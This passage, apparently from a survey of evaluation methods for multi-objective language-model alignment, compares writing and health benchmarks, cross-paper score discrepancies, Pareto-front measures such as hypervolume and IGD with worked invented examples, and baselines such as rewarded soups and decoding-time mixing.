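LongBench-Write separates length from quality. Each request states a required length, and the judge scores quality on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. A formula scores length. If l is the required length and l′ the actual one, the length score is

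100 · max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) when the reply is too long

100 · max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) when the reply is too short

A reply of twice the required length gets a length score of 67, and one of half the required length gets 50. When a paper reports both this score and the quality score, readers can tell directly whether a model reaches the requested length by adding substance or by padding. Zhang and colleagues report only the quality score, so their results can't show whether better writing came with worse control of length.

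HealthBench offers the most freedom to regroup its criteria. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. The judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The conversation's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points.

The example below is invented. A parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and two replies receive the same overall score.

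| Criterion | Points | Objective | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months needs urgent care | 10 | Safety | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin for the child | −8 | Safety | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to dose paracetamol by weight | 7 | Information | Met | Met |
| Explains when a fever needs treatment | 5 | Information | Met | Not met |
| Explains medical terms | 3 | Information | Met | Not met |

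Both replies earn 17 of 25 points, or 68%. If we group the points by objective, reply A scores 20% for safety and 100% for information, while reply B scores 100% for safety and 47% for information. A method that changed a model's reply from A to B would not change its overall HealthBench score, even though it removed dangerous advice and much of the explanation.

The physicians' points are a set of preference weights, and regrouping the criteria lets an evaluator replace them with others. HealthBench labels each criterion as concerning accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context or instruction-following. It has no label for safety, so the evaluator has to add one, ideally before seeing any results. Dosage advice, for example, could reasonably count as either safety or information, and choosing after seeing the results could favour one method. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and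 colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rebalances the weights of rubric criteria during training, but reports only one HealthBench number for each model.

### Changing the judge or the reference

SPARD's two creative-writing tests use different scales. In Creative Writing v3, Claude 3.7 grades replies to 32 prompts directly. In the creative part of Arena-Hard 2, GPT-4o compares each reply with one from OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model than the one being tested, and the score is a win rate. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 48.09 on the first test and 10.70 on the second, but the different scales make these scores impossible to compare.

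Zhi and colleagues nevertheless average these figures with five others. Compared with training on fixed, equal weights, SPARD raises the average by about 1.5 points for both main models. Roughly 60% of that gain comes from three tests with checkable answers, covering instruction-following, programming and science. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest contribution is a 3.03-point gain on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, or six more correct answers out of 198. The average is therefore a rather poor measure of open-ended writing.

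Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Huang and colleagues report that the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 39.91 on Arena-Hard, almost four times its score in SPARD. They describe the benchmark without naming its version or judge, so the higher score is not evidence of better writing.

Comparing gains does not solve the problem, because a method can appear twice as effective simply by being tested against a weaker reference. Suppose the win rate is a logistic function of the difference in quality between the model and the reference. SPARD raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 10.70% to 15.60%, a gain of 4.9 points. The same improvement in quality would take a model from 39.91% to 50.6%, a gain of 10.7 points, because the win rate changes fastest when the model and the reference are evenly matched.

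Correcting for the reference would not be enough either. On the logistic scale, the gap between two models should stay the same when only the reference changes. Between the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the gap is 1.80 in SPARD but 0.41 in Huang and colleagues' results. The prompts, the judge or the way the models generated their replies must also have contributed to the difference.

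Some WritingBench scores match across papers, but others are far apart, as these scores out of 100 show. The benchmark has no reference answer and supplies its own critic, which should make its scores easier to compare.

| Model | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.3 | 74.3 |
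| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 50.4 | 70.1 |

Chen and colleagues' Llama row probably contains an error, because its two numbers for each requirement are identical, which is not true of any other model. Such an error would not explain the nine-point difference for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which may come from different limits on reply length or other generation settings. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues report 57.0 and Huang and colleagues report 47.2.

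These discrepancies are larger than many of the gains that papers claim for new methods. A fair comparison requires rerunning every method with the same prompts, judge, reference and generation settings. Publishing the replies would let others score them with a different judge.

### Ceilings and overlap with training data

LongBench-Write's quality score is close to its ceiling. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 98.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98.34 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two 2025 models. The models differ more on WritingBench, where the same paper reports average scores of 82.4 and 69.5 across the six domains. LongBench-Write therefore leaves newer models almost no room to show an improvement in quality, although its length score may still be informative.

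AlpacaEval 2 compares models against reference answers from a 2023 model, which an untrained Qwen3-8B already beat 53.86% of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests. Win rates can still rise, but they increasingly measure how often a model beats one that few people would now choose to use.

MT-Bench can rank models differently from other benchmarks. In SPARD's tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored well above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the other six benchmarks but below it on MT-Bench, 75.06 to 77.93 on a scale of 100. Zhi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for all seven benchmarks, so that may not fully explain the difference. The newer model may be worse at two-turn conversations, or the judge may give higher scores for something the other benchmarks don't measure.

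On WritingBench, small models trained for writing now outscore much larger general ones. Writer-R1's 8B model scored 0.713 before training and 0.871 after, compared with 0.859 for Kimi-K2 and 0.837 for GLM-5.1. Part of the gain may come from the automatically generated rubric that Writer-R1 adds to each request before the model replies, which probably resembles the critic's criteria. Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement also appears with other evaluators, including human experts. That supports a real gain over the starting model, but it does not show that the 8B model writes better than Kimi-K2.

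Zhao and colleagues also checked their training prompts for overlap with WritingBench. They discarded any prompt that contained at least 10% of the three-token sequences in any single test request. Very few prompts met this threshold. The check helps catch copied requests, but a paraphrase could pass it. It also cannot show whether Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the training prompts, had been trained on the benchmark.

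SPARD's training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildBench, one of the benchmarks used to test SPARD, takes its tasks from the same collection, and Zhi and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. Any overlap would inflate the trained models' scores relative to those of the untrained models. It should matter less when comparing methods trained on the same prompts, and SPARD scored slightly lower on WildBench than training with fixed weights.

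### Matching benchmarks to purposes

None of the eight benchmarks measures the trade-off between safety and helpfulness across ordinary requests. HealthBench can measure it for medical advice, but a general test still needs one of the safety prompt sets described earlier. An overall win rate is still useful alongside separate scores, to check that gains on the named objectives have not made the text worse in ways those scores don't measure.

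| Purpose | Suitable benchmark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety against helpfulness | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with harmless questions added | New replies need a separate scorer for each objective |
| Style against constraint-following | WritingBench, using only the criteria about each requirement | Style and format scores can come from different requests |
| Length against substance | LongBench-Write, with both scores reported | Quality scores are near the ceiling |
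| Expert advice | HealthBench, with criteria regrouped | Covers only health and has no label for safety |
| Literary quality | Creative Writing v3, with rubric scores kept | Only 32 prompts |
| Empathy against frankness | EQ-Bench 3, with rubric scores kept | Few scenarios, mostly role-play |
| Check on overall preference | Arena-Hard 2 | Cannot show which objective changed |
| Comparison with older results | AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench | Dated reference answers in one, only 80 questions in the other |

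## Measuring a set of trade-offs

A benchmark score describes a model at one setting, so evaluators run a steerable model at several settings of the preference weights and record its average score on every objective at each setting. With two objectives, Lee and colleagues use eleven settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven pairs of averages for each method. Researchers then condense these pairs into a few summary measures, and which method ranks first can depend on the measure they use.

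Two invented models show how this happens. Each pair in the table gives the average scores on the first and second objectives.

| Weights requested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 9) | (4, 7) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| (1, 0) | (9, 1) | (7, 4) |

Model A improves the objective the user asks for more than model B does, but loses more on the other objective. When the two objectives have equal weights, model B does slightly better on both.

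### Four measures

Let W be the set of weights tested, J(w) the average reward vector of a model asked to follow the weights w, and w·J(w) the weighted sum of its scores. Lee and colleagues report four measures:

Hypervolume = volume of the union of the boxes between r and J(w), over all w in W

Inner product score = (1/|W|) · Σ w·J(w)

Worst-served preference = min over w of w·J(w)

Preference gap = max over w of w·J(w) − min over w of w·J(w)

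The r in the first formula is the reference point, a reward vector that should be worse than any result of interest. With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles. From r = (0, 0), model A's three rectangles together cover a strip 1 wide and 9 high, a second 4 wide and 5 high, and a third 4 wide and 1 high, for a total area of 33. Model B's cover 28 + 8.25 + 6 = 42.25.

| Measure | A | B | Better model |
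|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 33 | 42.25 | B |
| Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | 313 | 282.25 | A |
| Inner product score | 7.67 | 6.5 | A |
| Worst-served preference | 5 | 5.5 | B |
| Preference gap (lower is better) | 4 | 1.5 | B |

Hypervolume rises when a result moves outwards or fills an empty part of the front. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes it as the only common measure that is strictly Pareto-compliant, meaning that a set of results always scores higher than a set it dominates. It can also be computed without knowing the true front. But it ignores dominated results. If model B returned (2, 2) at an extra setting of (0.25, 0.75), its hypervolume would still be 42.25, although a user at that setting would get poor text. The model's inner product score would fall to 5.38, and the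 score for its worst-served preference would fall to 2.

The inner product score is the average result a user would get if every tested setting were equally likely. An objective with zero weight doesn't affect the score, so model A isn't penalized for scoring 1 on it. As with the refusals about yogurt, this is fair only if users mean 100% and 0% literally. A very good result at one extreme setting can also offset a bad result at another. The score for the worst-served preference shows the bad result, but it comes from a single setting, so chance affects it more.

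A small preference gap can mean that a model treats all users alike or that it ignores them. For example, a model that always returns (5, 5) has a gap of zero, and so does one that always returns (0, 0). Lee and colleagues warn about this ambiguity and interpret the gap together with the other measures.

### Moving the reference point

The reversal between the two hypervolume rows has a simple cause. Lowering the reference point from (0, 0) to (−t, −t) adds t times the model's highest score on the first objective, t times its highest score on the second, and t². The hypervolumes become

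A: 33 + 18t + t²

B: 42.25 + 14t + t²

and A overtakes B once t exceeds about 2.3. A distant reference point therefore turns hypervolume into a contest between each model's best single scores, and the compromises in the middle hardly matter.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point from their own results, taking the worst score on each objective across all methods and weights and subtracting 10% of the range. With only A and B in the comparison, this gives (0.2, 0.2), and B leads by 39.49 to 29.44. Suppose the evaluator adds a model C that scores (−2, −2) at every setting, which both A and B easily beat. The reference point moves to (−3.1, −3.1), and A now leads by 98.41 to 95.26, even though the text from A and B is unchanged.

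Tan and colleagues set the reference point at the worst values they observed across their experiments, with no margin. Any result with one of those worst values therefore has a box of zero width and contributes nothing. For A and B, the reference point would be (1, 1), so neither of A's extreme results would count, and A would score 16 and B 29.25.

*Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) separates measures that need only one set of results from measures that compare several sets and so give only relative information. Hypervolume is formally a one-set measure, but when its reference point is derived from the methods being compared, its values are relative to those methods and cannot be compared with values in another paper.

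This problem does not arise for tasks whose scores have a natural minimum. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) measures accuracy on most of its datasets, so it puts the reference point at zero. Win rates and rubric scores also have a minimum, but reward model scores generally do not.

Work on combinatorial optimization offers a better rule for such cases. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) generates solutions at random, keeps those that no other random solution dominates, and sets

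r_i = min_i − (max_i − min_i)/10

where min_i and max_i are the lowest and highest scores of the remaining solutions on objective i. The compared algorithms play no part in this. An evaluator of language models could do the same with replies sampled from the starting model, and publish the resulting point for others to use. One drawback remains, which *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) acknowledges for fixed points in general: a poor method may fall entirely below the reference point and score zero, however near or far it was.

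*APEX* (2026), a method for training image generators on four objectives, shows with real scores how much the choice of reference point can matter. Its reference point is the untrained model, and each trained model contributes a single result, so "hypervolume" is the product of the four gains after rescaling. Training only for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but lowered the score for freedom from visual defects from 4.07 to 4.06 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. Because those two scores fell below the reference point, the model's hypervolume was zero. The last column below gives the product recalculated from the published scores with the reference point at zero.

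| Trained model | Published hypervolume | Product measured from zero |
|---|---|---|
| APEX | 4.49 | 0.385 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| Human-preference score only | 1.11 | 0.312 |
| Legible text only | 0.00 | 0.343 |

APEX leads in both columns, but its advantage over fixed weights shrinks from elevenfold to about 8%, and the text specialist moves from last place to third. Starting from the untrained model is reasonable if every objective has to improve, but the elevenfold advantage does not mean that the images are eleven times better. The figures come from single training runs.

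### Shifting and stretching the scores

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to all its scores should not change the result of a comparison. It can change the result when models are compared by their worst-served preference. If every score on the first objective rises by 5, the score for model A's worst-served preference becomes 7.5 and model B's becomes 7, which reverses the original order.

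Adding a constant to an objective's scores does not change the difference between two models' inner product scores, so model A stays 1.17 ahead of model B. It does change the percentage lead. A leads by 18% on the original scores, but subtracting 5 from both objectives leaves 2.67 against 1.5, a lead of 78%. Such percentages are common in abstracts. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which steers a frozen model with a small reward model, claims improvements of 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product on a safety task. Without the reference point and the zero point of each scorer, neither percentage indicates how much better the text is.

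Changing the scale of one objective can change rankings too. Multiplying the first objective by 10 changes the values for the worst-served preference to 9 for A and 7 for B, which reverses their order again. Rescaling can also reorder inner product scores, as it did for the hunting replies. It doesn't change hypervolume rankings as long as the reference point is rescaled too, because every hypervolume is multiplied by 10. The scale still matters when comparing or averaging hypervolumes from different tasks.

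*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by reporting relative hypervolume. For each circuit-design problem, they pool the solutions from all models and trials and use the ones that no other solution dominates to approximate the true front. A model's score is its share of that front's hypervolume. The pooled front of A and B has a hypervolume of 46.25 measured from (0, 0), so A scores 71% and B scores 91%. These shares are easier to average across problems, but they fall whenever a strong new method is added to the pool.

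Rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 is another common remedy, but it often reintroduces the choice it was meant to remove. If the range is set by the results of the compared methods, one bad result stretches it and compresses the differences among the rest. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several models together to cover as much volume as possible. They transform each training score L, which is never positive, into max{(L + z)/z, 0}, where z is a constant they tune. Any score below −z becomes zero, so z acts as a reference point.

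A nonlinear transformation of the scores can change even the hypervolume ranking. Lee and colleagues score humour and faithfulness with a classifier's logit, the unbounded number that is converted into a probability. A rise in the logit from 4 to 6 adds as much width to a box in the hypervolume calculation as a rise from 0 to 2. In probability, the first rise is from 98.2% to 99.8% and the second is from 50% to 88%. A method can therefore gain hypervolume by raising the logits of text that was already classified as humorous or faithful.

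### Whether the right request gets the right text

Suppose model A swaps its results at the two extreme settings, so that it returns (9, 1) when the user asks for the second objective and (1, 9) when the user asks for the first. The three points are unchanged, so the hypervolume is still 33. The preference gap also stays at 4. But the inner product score drops from 7.67 to 2.33, and the score for the worst-served preference drops from 5 to 1. Hypervolume measures which trade-offs a model can reach, but a user also needs to know whether each setting produces the intended trade-off.

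A formula that Mukherjee and colleagues take from earlier work makes the reason visible. With scores measured from a reference point of zero, hypervolume is proportional to

average over random directions u of [ max over k of min over j of (y_kj / u_j)^M ]

where y_kj is the score of result k on objective j and M is the number of objectives. For each direction the formula picks whichever result k does best, and the weights that produced that result appear nowhere.

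The inner product score does depend on the match between request and result, but it mixes this with general quality. The two parts can be separated:

Inner product score = w̄·J̄ + (1/|W|) · Σ (w − w̄)·(J(w) − J̄)

Here w̄ is the average of the tested weights and J̄ is the average of the results. The first term, quality, is the model's expected score if the requested weights were shuffled at random. The second, steering, is the gain from following those requests. Model A's score of 7.67 is 5 for quality plus 2.67 for steering, and model B's 6.5 is 5.5 plus 1. With its settings crossed, A has a steering term of −2.67. The term is zero for a model whose outputs don't depend on the weights. Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change the steering term, but rescaling the objective does.

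Tan and colleagues test steering with preference compliance, the average cosine of the angle between the weights w and the result J(w). This measure would detect the crossed settings, since A's value would fall from 0.996 to 0.41. But a model can score high while ignoring the weights. Tan and colleagues use six settings, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on one objective. A model that returned the same positive score on both objectives, whatever the weights, would average 0.90 over those six. The compliance "above 0.9" that they report for their method is therefore weak evidence that it follows the weights.

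The angle has two other defects. It doesn't measure quality, since a reply with scores of (0.1, 0.9) gets the same compliance as one with (1, 9). It also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each scale. Adding 5 to the first objective changes A's scores from (5, 5) to (10, 5) and lowers its compliance at equal weights from 1 to 0.95.

### Distance from a pooled front

Inverted generational distance (IGD) starts from a set S of points on the Pareto front and measures how far a model's results lie from them:

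IGD = (1/|S|) · Σ over s in S of [ min over w of ‖s − J(w)‖ ]

Lower IGD values are better. A model scores well if it has a result near every part of the front, so IGD measures both quality and coverage. However, calculating IGD requires a reference front, and *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) questions how practical the metric is because that front should consist of densely and evenly spaced points.

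Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Tan and colleagues build a substitute by pooling the results of all the algorithms they evaluated and discarding the dominated ones. For A and B, this removes only A's (5, 5) and leaves five results. A's IGD is then 1.04 and B's is 1.44, so A ranks first. If the evaluator adds a near-copy of B, with results (4.1, 6.9), (5.4, 5.6) and (6.9, 4.1), the pool has three more points close to B's. A's IGD rises to 1.26 and B's falls to 0.95, so B now ranks first. Comparisons in this field often include similar methods, such as two merging methods, and a pooled front favours whichever group of similar methods has more entries.

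IGD can also rank a worse result above a better one. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (2020) traces this to IGD's lack of Pareto compliance. For example, a front might have two points, (10, 0) and (8, 8). A model that returns (7, 8) dominates one that returns (7, 7), but it has a worse IGD (4.77 compared with 4.52) because its higher score on the second objective puts it further from (10, 0). A variant called IGD+ counts only the shortfall on each objective. It ranks the two models correctly, giving the dominating model 2.00 and the other 2.21.

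Two further measures do not use the pooled front. One is maximum spread, which Tan and colleagues also report. It depends only on the distance between the lowest and highest score on each objective. On BeaverTails, their method has a spread of 1.4 and Rewards-in-Context has 0.6. A long front is useful if its ends are good, but spread also rises when one end gets much worse. If A's (1, 9) became (−20, 9), A's spread would rise from 8 to 21.

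The ε-indicator compares two sets directly. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of one model, makes its results match or beat all of the other's. A and B each need 2 to catch up with the other, so they tie on this measure. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which the ε-indicator fails to distinguish two sets even though one covers the front better. This can happen because the value comes from a single result on a single objective, so other differences between the sets don't affect it.

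### Four measures and four winners

Lee and colleagues' summarization results for MAESTRO show the same disagreements in practice. Each entry is the mean over five training runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product score | Worst-served preference | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 ± 0.014 | −0.274 ± 0.006 | 1.958 ± 0.039 |
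| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 ± 0.024 | **−0.184** ± 0.004 | 2.256 ± 0.042 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 ± 0.024 | −0.244 ± 0.012 | **1.324** ± 0.057 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | **0.670** ± 0.015 | −0.618 ± 0.041 | 3.139 ± 0.035 |
| MAESTRO | **1.478** ± 0.111 | 0.604 ± 0.041 | −0.282 ± 0.028 | 2.153 ± 0.214 |

A different method leads in each column. Panacea, which trains a single model and builds the weights into its parameters, has the best inner product score and the worst hypervolume. Its weighted score at its best-served preference, found by adding its gap to its score at the worst-served preference, is 2.52, compared with 2.07 for Bone Soups and 1.87 for MAESTRO. Its good average therefore depends heavily on one region of the weights, and at the other extreme it serves users worse than any other method. This imbalance probably also explains its low hypervolume,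 because a result that is excellent on one objective and poor on the other covers little area. For example, Model A's (9, 1) contributes 9 to the inner product sum, more than Model B's (7, 4) does, but it adds only 4 to A's hypervolume, while B's result adds 6 to B's.

Chance does not explain why Panacea ranks higher on inner product than on hypervolume. Its inner product score is 0.066 above MAESTRO's, more than three times the standard error of that difference, and its hypervolume is far below that of the next-worst method. MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied in hypervolume, but that result is less certain. MAESTRO's hypervolume varies four times as much from seed to seed as Bone Soups' does, so a single training run could easily have put MAESTRO well ahead or well behind.

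On BeaverTails, MAESTRO comes first on all four measures, both for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume is 10.59 ± 0.22, compared with 9.48 ± 0.11 for Bone Soups, and its score on the worst-served preference is 0.760, compared with 0.407. Leading on all four is much stronger evidence than leading on any one, since the choice of reference point might explain a lead in hypervolume but is unlikely to explain one in the inner product score as well. MAESTRO's hypervolumes of 10.59 on BeaverTails and 1.478 on summarization can't be compared, because the scorers and reference points differ.

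Training with five seeds measures how much the results vary with randomness in training. It doesn't measure how they would vary with other test prompts or other weights, and the scores here come from the same reward models used in training.

### How many weights, and how many objectives

Testing more settings can raise a model's hypervolume or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Model B's hypervolume, for example, would be 40 instead of 42.25 without its middle result. A hypervolume based on Tan and colleagues' six settings is therefore not comparable with one based on Lee and colleagues' eleven, even with the same scorers and reference point. The six settings also leave out (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't test how a method behaves when the user cares about only one objective.

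Chance also inflates hypervolume. Hypervolume counts only the outermost results, so an average that is too high by chance on one objective extends the front, while one that is too low is usually dominated by neighbouring results and ignored. Even a model that ignores the weights will show a slightly spread-out front if its replies are sampled afresh at each setting. The inner product score doesn't have this bias because it averages over errors in both directions.

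Evenly spaced weights do not guarantee evenly spaced results, as Lee and colleagues note, drawing on older work on weighted sums. Many settings may produce nearly the same text, while a small step between two others may cross most of the front. Adding settings where neighbouring results lie far apart makes sense, provided every method gets the same ones.

The number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. Steps of 0.1 give 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 19,448 for eight. Lee and colleagues test 13 for three objectives, covering the corners, the edges and part of the interior. Testing so few is sensible, but it leaves large regions unexamined, so a "worst-served preference" is only the worst of the 13 tested.

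Hypervolume also becomes harder to compute, but this is often manageable. The exact formula in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper adds and subtracts overlaps for every subset of the results, so the work doubles with each additional result. Thirteen results have 8,191 non-empty subsets, which a computer can process quickly. For larger sets, evaluators can estimate the volume from random samples. In the bound that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, the error scales with √(2^M/N) for M objectives and N samples, so going from three objectives to eight requires 32 times as many samples to keep the same error bound.

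Adding objectives makes hypervolume harder to interpret, which is a bigger problem than the extra computation. A single result that lies 10% further from the reference point on every objective has 21% more hypervolume with two objectives and 114% more with eight. Small gains on each objective therefore produce large percentage gains in hypervolume, as they did for APEX with four objectives.

### Ranking without weights

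Every measure so far depends on some judgement about how much each objective counts. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) show how to rank methods without such a judgement. They compare decoding methods, each a model paired with a rule for choosing its next token, on coherence, diversity and perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model). They use partial orders, in which one method ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates the other. If each is better on something, neither ranks above the other.

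Comparing methods only by which one scores higher on each objective avoids the problems of scale. Adding a constant to a score, multiplying it by a positive number or replacing a logit with a probability leaves the order unchanged. The comparison needs no reference point, and adding a weak method cannot change how two others compare.

For text, the comparison also has to combine many prompts. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) does this with generalized stochastic dominance. Roughly, one decoding strategy ranks above another if its text has at least as high an expected value under every valuation consistent with the metrics. The paper compares six sources of text, five decoding strategies and human writers, on an automatic score and two human ratings. It reports which of the six are not strictly dominated by any other.

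The drawback is that there may be no winner. The members of the final set are incomparable, so someone who has to deploy one model still has to choose. Garces Arias and colleagues also offer a summary metric for people who need a complete ranking, but any such metric requires a decision about how the indicators trade off against each other.

Dominance can rank fewer pairs of methods as the number of objectives grows. If two methods' scores are independent and equally likely to favour either, one method dominates the other half the time with two objectives, a quarter of the time with three and less than 1% of the time with eight. A trivial loss on one objective can also prevent a method from dominating another, even if it gains a lot elsewhere. The text specialist in APEX's comparison lost 0.01 on one score, which alone would have prevented it from ranking above the untrained model. Evaluators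 can reduce this problem by treating differences within sampling error as ties.

A partial order applied at each setting ranks the invented model B above A at equal weights and leaves the two unranked at both ends. The ranking at equal weights is safer than any from the summary measures because it holds for every reference point and every scale. But leaving the models unranked at the ends ignores the user's weights, which the evaluator knows. A user who asks for (0, 1) has said that only the second objective matters, and for that user A's 9 is better than B's 7.

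## Comparison with models trained on a single reward

A front shows which trade-offs a method offers. To claim that the method improves on ordinary single-reward training, its developers have to compare it with a model trained that way. This can be a specialist or an overall-preference model. A specialist learns from only one objective, such as helpfulness. An overall-preference model learns from one score meant to cover everything people want, typically from a reward model trained on comparisons in which people simply picked the better reply.

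### What each baseline can test

An ideal specialist marks one end of the attainable range, because no model with the same starting model and the same β can score higher on E[r₁] − β · KL, where r₁ is the specialist's objective. A steerable model set to 100% of that objective should therefore come close to the specialist, and any shortfall measures what it lost by also covering every other setting. A higher average r₁ from the steerable model would not show that its method is better, since it would mean either that the model drifted further from the starting model or that the specialist's training was incomplete.

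Outscoring a single-reward model on an objective it wasn't trained on proves very little. When two objectives conflict, training on one lowers the score on the other, as with Tan and colleagues' helpfulness-only model. The single-reward model often ends up scoring lower on the other objective than the model it started from, so a developer could outscore it there without any further training.

Two specialists together provide a harder test. If a program sends each prompt to one of them at random, the average scores lie on the straight line between the two specialists' results. This requires no training beyond that of the specialists. A front that falls below the line is worse, on average, than choosing between the specialists at random.

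A developer who didn't separate the objectives would deploy the overall-preference model, so comparing against it tests whether separating them was worthwhile. Suppose this model scores (6, 6), while model A from the previous section returned (1, 9), (5, 5) and (9, 1). Users who care about only one objective get a weighted score of 9 from A and 6 from the overall model. Users who weight the two equally get 5 from A and 6 from the overall model. If more than three quarters of users want equal weights and the rest care about only one objective, the overall model serves users better on average, although A has the more impressive front.

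There is also reason to expect the overall model to do well, because people who choose between whole replies can consider how qualities combine. For example, they can treat a confident tone as a virtue in a correct answer and a fault in a false one. A weighted sum of separate scores for tone and accuracy cannot represent this interaction.

### Building a dial from specialists

Several methods use specialists as raw material. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist per objective and average their parameters:

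θ(w) = Σ w_m θ_m

Here θ_m is the list of parameters of the specialist for objective m. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so an equal average of two specialists need not behave like a compromise between them. The method relies on the specialists having the same architecture and the same pre-trained starting point, which keeps their parameters close together. Its formal assumption is that, for every objective k and all merging weights λ that sum to one,

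J_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i J_k(θ_i)

where J_k is a model's average score on objective k. The right-hand side is exactly what the coin toss earns, so the assumption amounts to saying that merging is at least as good as picking a specialist at random. Rame and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that the merged models trace the whole Pareto front.

The experiment compared merged models with separate models trained at each setting of the reward weights, using summaries by LLaMA-7B and one reward model each for completeness and factuality. Performance was measured as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367, about 8% worse than the 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit posts, the two were practically equal, at 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate training.

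More recent work has found that the weights a user requests are often poor merging weights. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) report that merging with the requested weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted score on summarization. They argue that the best merge also depends on the prompt, because a safe question and a risky one have different fronts. Their method adds a small network that sets how much of each specialist to use at each layer, based on the text.

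Rame and colleagues suggest that users of rewarded soups can choose the merging weights on validation examples, which requires no further training. Lee and colleagues used the requested weights directly when they compared rewarded soups with MAESTRO, so their baseline may have been weaker than necessary.

*Bone Soups* (2025) replaces the specialists with models trained on skewed mixtures of the objectives. With two objectives, one model learns from weights (b, 1 − b) and the other from (1 − b, b), and the merging weights then have to undo the skew. If averaging parameters had the same effect as averaging rewards, the share λ of the first model needed for a weight w on the first objective would follow from

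λb + (1 − λ)(1 − b) = w, which gives λ = (w − 1 + b)/(2b − 1)

With b = 0.7, equal weights give λ = 0.5. Putting all the weight on the first objective gives λ = 1.75, so the merged parameters are 1.75 times the first model's minus 0.75 times the second's. This requires the assumption behind rewarded soups to hold outside the range between the trained models as well.

The closer b is to 0.5, the more alike the two models are and the further the formula must be extrapolated. At b = 0.6, putting all the weight on the first objective requires λ = 3. That may be why Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at b = 0.6, the value they say the original paper recommends. They used 0.7 in their own comparison.

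Multi-objective decoding, introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), keeps the specialists separate and mixes their predictions for each next token a, given the text s so far:

π_w(a | s) ∝ Π π_m(a | s)^{w_m}

The justification comes from the exact solution to the RLHF problem, in which an ideal specialist gives a reply a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r_m/β). If we raise each specialist's probability to the power w_m and multiply the results, the product is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), where R is the weighted sum of rewards. This is the ideal model for the requested weights. The argument assumes that the specialists share the same vocabulary, starting model and β, and that each is close to its ideal.

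It also applies to whole replies, while the method mixes one token at a time. Suppose a reply can open in two ways, and both specialists give each opening a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, one specialist continues with a blunt list 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. After the second opening, both always write a list with legal advice. With equal weights, the correct mixture over whole replies uses the first opening 37.5% of the time. Token-by-token mixing uses it 50% of the time, because the specialists' disagreement appears only later. It therefore produces the compromise, the list with legal advice, less often than it should. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* acknowledges that mixing at the token level may reduce quality. The method also requires more computation than a merged model, because it runs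 every specialist for every token.

### One rating or a list of criteria

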